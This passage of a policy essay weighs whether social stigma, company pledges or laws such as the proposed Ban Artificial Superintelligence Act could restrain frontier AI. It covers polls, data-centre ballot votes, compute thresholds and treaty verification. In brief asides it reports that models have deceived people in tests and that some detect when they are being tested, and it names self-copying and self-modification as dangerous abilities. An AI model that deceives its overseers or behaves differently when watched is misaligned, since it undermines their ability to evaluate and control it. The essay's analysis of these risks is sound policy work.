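Readers who replied to Miller thought AI's promised benefits were too large for a taboo to hold. A taboo on human cloning cost few companies any money, but a country might decide it needed advanced AI for its security. One reader pointed out that AI research is easier to do in private than nuclear or genetic research, which needs controlled materials or special laboratories. Another expected a backlash to target the wrong things, because misuse of ordinary AI would anger the public more than training frontier models would.

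Events in 2026 mostly support the sceptics who doubt that stigma would deter investors. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but investors still bought Anthropic's shares in the largest public offering in history. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and they are unlikely to shun the companies that make them. But Rodriguez notes that a slowdown could apply to training more powerful models without affecting existing ones. Stigma could be limited in the same way, so people who like their chatbot wouldn't necessarily oppose it.

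The evidence about researchers is more mixed. WLRN reports that one researcher left Anthropic in September and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. More than 1,100 others signed the July letter without leaving the industry, which suggests they thought their work needed limits but weren't ashamed of it. If Amodei is right about recruits, reputation can move researchers from one AI company to another, but Miller's argument requires them to leave the field.

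A campaign for stigma could also divide the public by party. One reader who replied to Miller's later post *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI* objected that Miller wanted to keep AI out of partisan politics but then described it as a liberal project. Liberals who hadn't thought much about AI might start to support it for that reason. Miller's forecast runs to 2043, so it's too early to reject, but nothing close to the stigma he described had appeared by the end of 2026.

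### Do norms erode faster than laws in this field?

Both of the pledges that ended were shorter-lived than Prohibition, and much shorter-lived than the state bans on nuclear plants, the first of which was repealed after 33 years. A likely reason is that pledges are easier to change than laws, since a company can revise its own policy whenever its leaders agree. Anthropic's published version history lists three further revisions of its scaling policy in April and May 2026. Some of these may be minor, but few legislatures could amend a law three times in two months.

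These dropped pledges don't settle whether norms erode faster than laws. They are well known partly because companies dropped them, and a fair test would take every promise AI companies made in, say, 2018–2023 and count how many survive. The laws on frontier AI are also too recent to show how long they will last. And AI changes so quickly that a law passed in 2023 might have needed rewriting as soon as Anthropic's policy from that year did. Anthropic's models were essentially chat programs when it wrote the policy, and by 2026 they could write and run code by themselves.

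Anthropic's policy offers a rough comparison because only part of it became law. California, New York and the European Union have moved to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic had done voluntarily. No law required a pause. In 2026 Anthropic kept publishing its plans and dropped its commitment to pause. We would expect this if laws hold better than norms, but publishing a document is also much easier than stopping work, so Anthropic might have kept publishing without the laws.

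In February, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, but in November of that year it voluntarily delayed a training run, which was close to what it had refused to keep promising. This also complicates the idea that the norm eroded, since the concern behind the pledge seems to have grown. A written pledge is therefore a poor measure of a norm, much as whether a law is on the books is a poor measure of its practical force.

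Competition may explain more of this history than either pledges or norms. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety policy to allow weaker requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Rodriguez. Such conditions are understandable, but they make joint restraint fragile. Suppose five companies will each slow down only if all the others do, and each is 80% likely to be willing. The chance that all five are willing is

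0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%.

(These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each company decides independently. If companies copy one another, as they did with their scaling policies, the chance could be higher.)

A formal agreement between the companies would help, but it could be illegal. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree to, and a promise to delay products can look like a cartel. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises AI companies on this problem. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. The law may therefore have to change before AI developers can enforce a norm on one another.

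The same competition could weaken laws. Anthropic's explanations for dropping its commitment and for slow government action both involve the fear of falling behind. If that fear grows, companies may drop pledges while legislators relax statutes, and we would be wrong to conclude that one decline caused the other. Unlike a company's own pledge, a law can bind every company in a country at once, which can remove the fear of falling behind domestic rivals but not foreign ones. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

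## Which laws restrict frontier AI, and what public support do they have?

Almost no law in force in December 2026 forbids companies from training more powerful AI models. The laws that apply to frontier developers mostly require them to publish safety plans, assess risks and report accidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go much further, but it is still in committee. So nobody can yet observe whether a legal ban on frontier AI would outlast a change in social norms. We can examine which rules legislators have been willing to pass and how firmly the public supports stricter ones.

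### Laws already passed

| Law | Main duties for frontier developers | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | Duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained power to fine companies in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
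| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan, report incidents | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

All three laws use a compute threshold, which is a set number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a ban, because the European Commission can order a company to restrict a risky model or withdraw it from the European market. But that power covers only sales, so the company could keep training the model. The Act also prohibits some uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Enforcement for general-purpose models has only just begun. Forkast (2026), a news site, reports that the EU has requested information from more than 30 AI companies under Article 91 of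 the Act.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed SB 53, a less strict law that relies on disclosure. Freitas-Groff found the same pattern among failed bills in the US Congress.

Federal policy is mostly voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and audits. The accord may work more like a norm than a law. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points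 out that such commitments can still shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that didn't sign.

### What the proposed ban would do

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

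The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and they cover different systems.

**The ban.** The sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that either exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. A model that could design a catastrophic virus might therefore count even if it were worse than people at most other work. The first test will be harder to apply, since somebody has to choose which domains to include and which people to compare the model with.

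The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Casar also wants to stop AI from developing new AI in place of humans. These provisions may matter more in practice than the definition of superintelligence, because researchers have already observed models deceiving people in tests. If the regulator interpreted the list strictly, it might cover models that companies already sell.

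The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a proposed pause that would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they hadn't yet released. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules, and its secretary would adjust the threshold every year. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and the required rules were in place.

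To see what 10²⁵ operations means, suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would reach the line in

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. (The chip's speed is illustrative.) The same cluster would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷.

According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, said on 30 November that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about 100 times below the computing used for leading models, and that it could burden small developers and so favour the largest ones. He was responding to Amodei's call for federal safety legislation, not necessarily to the Sanders bill. His argument has some force against a rule that requires expensive paperwork, but less against a pause, because the largest developers would lose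 the most by stopping. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill for federal testing of advanced AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, changed or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

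Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

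Kahan's argument about reluctant juries applies here. A jury might readily convict someone who recklessly built a system that killed people, but it might not send an engineer to prison for fine-tuning a model slightly above the compute threshold when nobody was hurt, particularly if the alarm of 2026 had passed. Some of the milder penalties may therefore be more useful than the 20-year sentence.

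The condition for ending the pause also creates an odd incentive. Opponents of most bans can weaken enforcement by cutting the agency's staff, as New York weakened Prohibition by withdrawing its police and courts. Here, if Congress or the president refused to staff the department, the pause would legally continue, possibly for years, but hardly anyone would enforce it. A president who disliked the pause might instead appoint a secretary willing to write weak rules quickly, or to raise the threshold if the law allowed it.

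### The bill after the midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, who had joined Casar in introducing the House bill, called for the party to put the bill's main measures at the top of its agenda. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, separates her demands into a temporary pause, a new regulator and a permanent ban. Congress could pass any one of these without the others.

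Both bills were still in committee after the election, the House version in the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate version in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first, so supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

A Democratic majority makes hearings and votes much more likely, but it doesn't make the ban likely to become law soon. Trump opposes strict federal control of AI. The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release, which the bill would require. If he vetoed a ban, overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

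Supporters of AI safety disagree about the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes endorsements from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Roll Call reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, called for "a more measured approach" while praising the sponsors. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. ExecutiveGov reports a less ambitious effort by ten House members from both parties, who asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills.

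### Regulation, a pause and a ban in the polls

Americans support AI regulation by large margins. In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible. About 80% chose rules and 9% chose speed. This result is more convincing than if Gallup had simply asked whether AI should have rules, because the question mentioned a drawback. But slower development is a vague drawback, and the majority might well have been smaller if the question had mentioned losing to China or delaying medical research.

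Support for stopping development is harder to measure. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want superintelligence once it is safe with people who never want it, and only the second group supports what Sanders calls a permanent ban. Support for a permanent ban in this poll is therefore at most 64%, and may be much lower.

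The poll also doesn't measure support for the bill's pause, which would begin with models far less capable than superintelligence. Many people who fear superintelligence may still want better chatbots. Rodriguez's figure that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast doesn't show support for the pause either, because they may prefer safety tests, slower progress or a complete stop.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter says that, for now, the new term means the same as the existing legal definition of AI. If the usage catches on, people asked about banning superintelligence might think the question covers all AI, so polls from before and after the order may not be comparable.

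These results don't show that there is a norm against building advanced AI, because the pollsters didn't ask whether people expect disapproval for working at an AI company. The results also don't show how much people care, which Freitas-Groff's work suggests matters more for whether a law passes or survives. The votes on data centres are better evidence of this, though they concern a different issue.

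### The votes on data centres

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that 40 of the 41 results favoured new limits or requirements. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for certain industrial projects.

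Totals vary, mostly because people counted at different times or included different elections. According to Ballotpedia figures in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026), there were at least 50 measures in the whole of 2026, and voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November, favouring limits in 46.

Most of the November measures were in Ohio, and many were not complete bans. A common type capped a data centre's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some restrictions lasted only 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six places that banned construction outright. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. This requirement prevents local politicians from repealing the ban themselves, much as Prohibition's supporters tried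 to protect their policy by putting it in the Constitution.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters overall rejected data centre development, as did nearly 80% in Joliet, Illinois. Citizens, not elected officials, had initiated more than half of the measures. An organiser canvassing in northern Florida found that people kept bringing up their utility bills and data centres.

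Voters mostly objected to how data centres affect the places where they live. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. Other reports add noise, air pollution and water. In Memphis, which Mother Jones treats as the origin of much of the movement, Black-led groups had challenged pollution and a lack of public oversight at Elon Musk's xAI facility.

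Landes and Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* both caution against treating these votes as opposition to AI itself. That seems right, since someone who votes against a data centre because it might raise her electricity bill may use a chatbot every day. She might not object if the company built its own power station in a desert. The poll Heatmap published in August, in which 75% opposed data centres in their communities, has the same limitation as Gallup's question about nuclear plants nearby.

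The two issues are partly linked. Mother Jones cites a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. The poll combined the two, so it doesn't show how many people were worried about superintelligence, but politicians who see such results will probably pay attention to both. In March 2026, Sanders had already tried to connect them with a bill that would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Congress, 2026). Voters angry about their electricity bills could support it, as could researchers who fear human extinction.

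Local bans had hardly reduced data center construction by November. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts were due to come online by 2027. These figures may understate the bans' effect, because they leave out projects that companies never proposed and many of the bans were new. Even so, a developer turned away by one town can often try another, and state law may protect projects that already have approval.

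### Did the rules weaken as concern grew?

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. They will now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it has since become law. Companies had complained about the burden, and the technical standards meant to help them comply were late.

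But the duties for frontier models went ahead on schedule, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in the same month the high-risk duties would have started. So the postponement weakened an AI law before it took full effect, but it didn't relax Europe's controls on frontier development. The high-risk rules also affect far more companies, including many that only use AI, so more companies had reason to complain.

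The main threat to state AI laws in the United States has been that Congress could pass a law overriding them. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the laws in California and New York remained valid.

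The definition of AI in a federal override would determine how much state law it cancelled. Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, defines AI to include any artificial system that learns from experience and improves when exposed to data. A definition that wide could extend the override to rules on hiring software and medical devices as well as frontier models. Executive Order 14434 directed a White House adviser to propose, by late November, a new federal definition that only Congress can adopt.

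As concern grew, California and New York passed new laws, the EU began enforcing its rules on the largest models, and the Senate overwhelmingly rejected an override, so these events don't show that rules generally weakened. Legislators weakened or blocked the rules that would have cost many companies money, and passed rules that mostly required a few large companies to document what they were doing. That is consistent with public concern having some influence, but it could also mean that companies largely decide which laws survive.

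### Do organised interests decide how long these laws last?

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of why companies may get a safety law repealed even when it does more good than harm. As an illustration, suppose repeal would be worth $1 billion to five companies together and would cost each of 100 million people $50 in extra risk. The public would lose $5 billion, five times what the companies would gain. But each company could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars on lobbying, while no individual would spend even $50 on a campaign that her contribution won't decide.

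AI companies and their owners have spent heavily on elections. According to Mother Jones, Musk spent $474 million in the 2026 midterms on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI. The New Republic reports that leading AI firms spent millions of dollars on both sides of Ohio races.

The data centre votes are a problem for Olson's theory, though. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, yet the companies' side lost almost everywhere. The group has a reason to emphasise the gap, but even a much smaller one would be striking. The spending was evidently not enough to change the minds of voters who could see the cost of a data centre on their bills, lived near the proposed sites, and could decide the matter directly.

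A law on training frontier models has none of these features. Nobody is billed for a risky training run, and legislators or agency officials will decide most of the details. Even a popular vote may not bind legislators, as Missouri's sick leave law showed. I expect organised interests to matter much more for frontier AI laws than they did in the November votes, especially once the issue is no longer in the news.

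The organised interests also disagree with each other. A large developer with hundreds of safety staff can publish a risk plan cheaply, so it may support a disclosure law that burdens smaller rivals more. Some AI employees are campaigning for the ban. The data centre industry may also divide. National Law Review notes that new limits make existing sites more valuable by reducing the competition they face, so the owners of those sites could come to favour the restrictions.

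This suggests that disclosure laws will last longer than a ban would. Disclosure requires little of the largest companies and gives them some protection from criticism. A permanent ban on superintelligence would prohibit what several of them are trying to build, and unlike match manufacturers, they have no substitute that would earn them the same profits. They would have a strong reason to keep campaigning for repeal after most voters had lost interest.

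### Would general law last longer?

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Dickinson argues that legislators should rarely write laws for particular technologies. He thinks societies usually marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it too hastily. The Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later feared it. Novels, comic books, radio and video games caused similar alarm.

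Dickinson gives several reasons why laws written this way turn out badly. Legislators can't know how a technology will develop, so they fix rules before anyone understands the problem. Large companies influence the rules and can afford to comply with them. Revising a regulation is so slow and legally risky that agencies often leave it alone, which he and other scholars call ossification. One of his examples is a Mississippi law that requires social media companies to check users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state.

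General law avoids many of these problems. Rules against fraud and negligence don't mention any machine, so they don't go out of date when the machine changes. Dickinson accepts that legislators sometimes need to change the law, but he wants those changes to be "rare, modest, and general". The English ban on gig mills supports his case, and a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could become outdated in the same way.

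The best reply is that general law lasts partly because it permits the practice. Negligence law doesn't forbid anyone to train a dangerous model. It lets victims sue afterwards, and that may be too late. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is at most

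1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

It will therefore take the gamble for any profit above $10 billion, even though the gamble costs everyone else far more. These figures are illustrative and exclude insurance and criminal penalties. If the harm were large enough to destroy the courts, expected liability would deter it even less.

The history of other technologies also counts against Dickinson's argument. Match workers could have benefited from general rules about careless employers, but phossy jaw continued until governments banned white phosphorus. Someone who develops skin cancer can't show which factory's CFCs contributed to it, so lawsuits were never a realistic remedy for damage to the ozone layer. Governments banned both substances by name, and both bans worked for decades.

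The bans on white phosphorus and CFCs lasted because the substances stayed the same, whereas the machines called gig mills may have changed. Whether a ban lasts depends more on whether the thing it names will stay the same than on whether the law is general or specific.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would use both a capability definition and a compute threshold. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so the definition could still make sense in fifty years, but officials would struggle to tell whether a model had met it. They could check the compute threshold much more easily, though it is much more likely to need changing.

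## Could a ban on frontier AI training stay enforceable?

Training a frontier AI model is currently an industrial activity, carried out by a few companies in large data centres full of specialised chips that very few suppliers can make. The bans on white phosphorus and CFCs suggest that a state can enforce a ban on an industrial activity without much help from the public. But developers need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability, so training may not stay industrial for long.

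### Why governments could monitor training today

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, although a few chips can run it afterwards. The supply chain for these chips has several chokepoints. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but copying the existing one in secret would be hard for anyone.

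Large data centres are also hard to hide because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues measure a site's computing capacity in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. They think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that a site with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

### The proposed treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting progress towards superintelligence. Their draft treaty would begin with the United States and China, and its main provisions are:

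- Countries prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need none.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.
- Each country registers these chips within 120 days, updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any.
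- Countries prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

The limits on training and on chips fit together. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second under good conditions, so they would reach 10²² operations in

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week. Reaching 10²⁴ would take them two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore do a small training run, but would find a prohibited one impractical.

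Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, so any limit is partly a guess. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four set a limit above which training is illegal, and those limits vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

### How a fixed threshold loses its force

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the number needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of 6 each year. After two years, it takes

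10²⁵ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²³.

The table repeats this calculation for three rates. It also gives the number of chips that could do the training in 29 days, which is 10,000 today at the chip speed assumed earlier.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Chips needed after two years | Time until 10²² operations are enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 6.3 years |
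| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 280 | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 3 | 1.7 years |

A law against training runs above 10²⁵ operations would stop preventing this capability almost at once. The law would remain on the books but lose its practical force, without any change in norms. Prohibition failed because people broke the law, but this ban would fail even if every company obeyed it, so neither more inspectors nor stronger disapproval of lawbreakers would help.

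How soon this happens depends heavily on how fast training efficiency improves. David Sacks's estimate implies that leading models now use about 100 times more than 10²⁵ operations. By that estimate, developers limited to 10²⁵ operations could match today's best models in about four years if efficiency triples each year, but in little more than one year if it improves 60-fold each year.

The faster rates may not continue under a ban, because researchers achieved them while companies were spending enormous sums on AI. Small clusters may also benefit less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites evidence that the value of several important innovations depends on the scale of training. But progress can come in jumps. The paper also cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2,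 which is nearly two years' progress at the slowest rate in the table.

Training thresholds also miss what a model gains from more computing while it runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the amount of initial training as an example of a measure that went wrong, because this later computing and other kinds of training have become more important. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime attaches duties to training, and none to running a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

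### Which losses could governments reverse?

Barnett lists efficiency as one of 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments can't track or monitor chips | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Training thresholds stop working | 0 | 2 | 2 |
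| Someone develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Restraint becomes politically infeasible | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The four reversible problems are subversion of chip monitoring, the influence of AI companies, countries' refusal of international inspection, and weak deterrence. Three of them are political. Public support for AI and society's dependence on it are in the "difficult" column.

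If these ratings are right, a temporary loss of support would do more lasting damage to an AI ban than to most other bans. When Italians turned against nuclear power again in 2011, their vote could still stop new reactors. But if an AI ban lapsed for five years and the public then wanted it back, developers would have more efficient methods and might have released dangerous models, so reinstating the ban might not restore its effect.

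Barnett also works at MIRI, so readers should expect him to take these dangers seriously. The ratings are his judgements, with no data to distinguish "difficult" from "almost impossible". Some are easy to accept, since researchers can't unlearn a published method and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Company influence is less obviously reversible, because a few rich companies would strongly oppose a ban.

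He concedes that nobody could recognise a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. But a government could use that argument to justify almost any precaution at any time. The argument works better for his less demanding recommendations, such as tracking chips, which would help even a government that only wanted to enforce safety tests.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

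The obvious remedy is to let officials lower the threshold. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could do so immediately in an emergency. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto its approval.

Inertia usually protects a ban, but it weakens a ban on frontier AI training by keeping the ban's numerical threshold unchanged. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls the general problem "governance misspecification", in which a legal rule no longer matches its purpose.

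A law could instead lower the threshold every year unless officials decided otherwise. Official inaction would then help keep the law effective, but legislators would have to guess how fast to lower the threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability initially takes 10²⁵ operations to train, and the law sets its limit there. Each year the limit falls to a third of its previous level, while training efficiency improves sixfold. After two years the limit would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, but training the dangerous capability would take only a quarter of that.

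A lower threshold also covers more people. A ban at 10²⁵ operations affects a small number of companies, while one at 10²² affects anyone who can run 16 H100s for a week. Scher and colleagues accept that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if efficiency kept improving, and that monitoring them would not be morally desirable. So a ban that began like the one on CFCs could come to resemble Prohibition, with far too many potential violators for the state to watch, and it would then need public support that it did not need at first.

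### Why limits on research need researchers' consent

Governments could try to slow the trend instead of keeping up with it. Barnett thinks they would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The draft treaty prohibits work that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train, but permits work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

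These limits are much harder to enforce than limits on hardware. Scher cites a study of two well-known models, which found that around half of the innovations behind them took less computing capacity to develop than 8 H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Researchers are easier to detect when they use more chips to confirm that an idea works at scale, but they have already developed the idea by then.

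Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, from interviews to automated code reviews. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. Whistleblowing is the private reporting that Acemoglu and Jackson's model depends on, so it would decline if researchers lost faith in the ban or broke it themselves. Rewards can partly offset this decline. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

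The norm among researchers matters most here. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so officials could plausibly interview many of them. But if researchers rejected the ban, officials would get few reports of violations, even if millions of voters approved of it.

Scher estimates that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to about 1–10% of its earlier level, partly through fear of prison and partly through stigma. He calls the figure speculative. Suppose efficiency triples each year at full effort, and progress slows in proportion to effort. The time needed for a tenfold improvement is then

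ln 10 ÷ (effort × ln 3) years.

That is 2.1 years at full effort, 4.2 years at 50% and 21 years at 10%. If stigma faded and effort rose from 10% to 50% of its old level, a threshold would become ineffective five times as fast. The calculation probably overstates the ban's effectiveness, because the remaining researchers would presumably try the most promising ideas first.

Scientists and programmers have accepted some restrictions on their work and resisted others. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. American export rules treated cryptography as a weapon until 1996, but many programmers opposed the rules and strong encryption spread abroad anyway. AI researchers could support a ban or resist it. Many signed the July 2026 letter about slowing progress,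 but the letter didn't call on governments to criminalize their colleagues' research.

Their consent may also become less important. AI companies are trying to automate research, and a secret project with capable enough models would need computing power but few human experts, so fewer people could refuse the work or report it.

### Defining what the ban forbids

Some campaigners would avoid technical thresholds by banning any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post from September 2025, objects that such a law would apply too late, because nobody would be left to prosecute once extinction had proved a system illegal. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at all kinds of thinking.) The lawyer wants legislators to ban specific abilities that come before a catastrophe, such as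 self-copying without human help, and expects companies' lawyers to exploit anything vaguer.

tsvibt (2024), in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, had asked whether vagueness is really a fatal problem, since courts apply vague definitions all the time. The lawyer replies that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder, but not a mistake about a system that could kill everyone. Vagueness probably has different effects on different people. A lone researcher may avoid a whole field because she can't tell where the line is, while a company with a large legal department may treat the same uncertainty as room to operate.

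The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which looks like the definition the lawyer criticises. But it also presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is trying to build superintelligence, so officials wouldn't have to prove what the system could do. However, this makes the ban depend again on computing thresholds, which the lawyer calls a blunt proxy.

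Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing it afterwards may be too late, because no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Some models also detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

The lawyer recommends rules as precise as nuclear ones, which use quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium. That number stays useful because plutonium, like white phosphorus, doesn't change, whereas the abilities that a given amount of compute can produce do. A statute might do better to name the abilities it aims to prevent and require an agency to recalculate the compute threshold from them, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act partly does.

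### What chip export controls reveal about state capacity

The United States already bans exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and its enforcement of that ban gives some idea of how well it can track them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls. According to *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState that relays reporting by The Atlantic, BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas. BIS has asked Congress for 290 more. Three or four agents at a time had reportedly been guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department cited threats against him and said it had increased the number of agents, but gave no figures.

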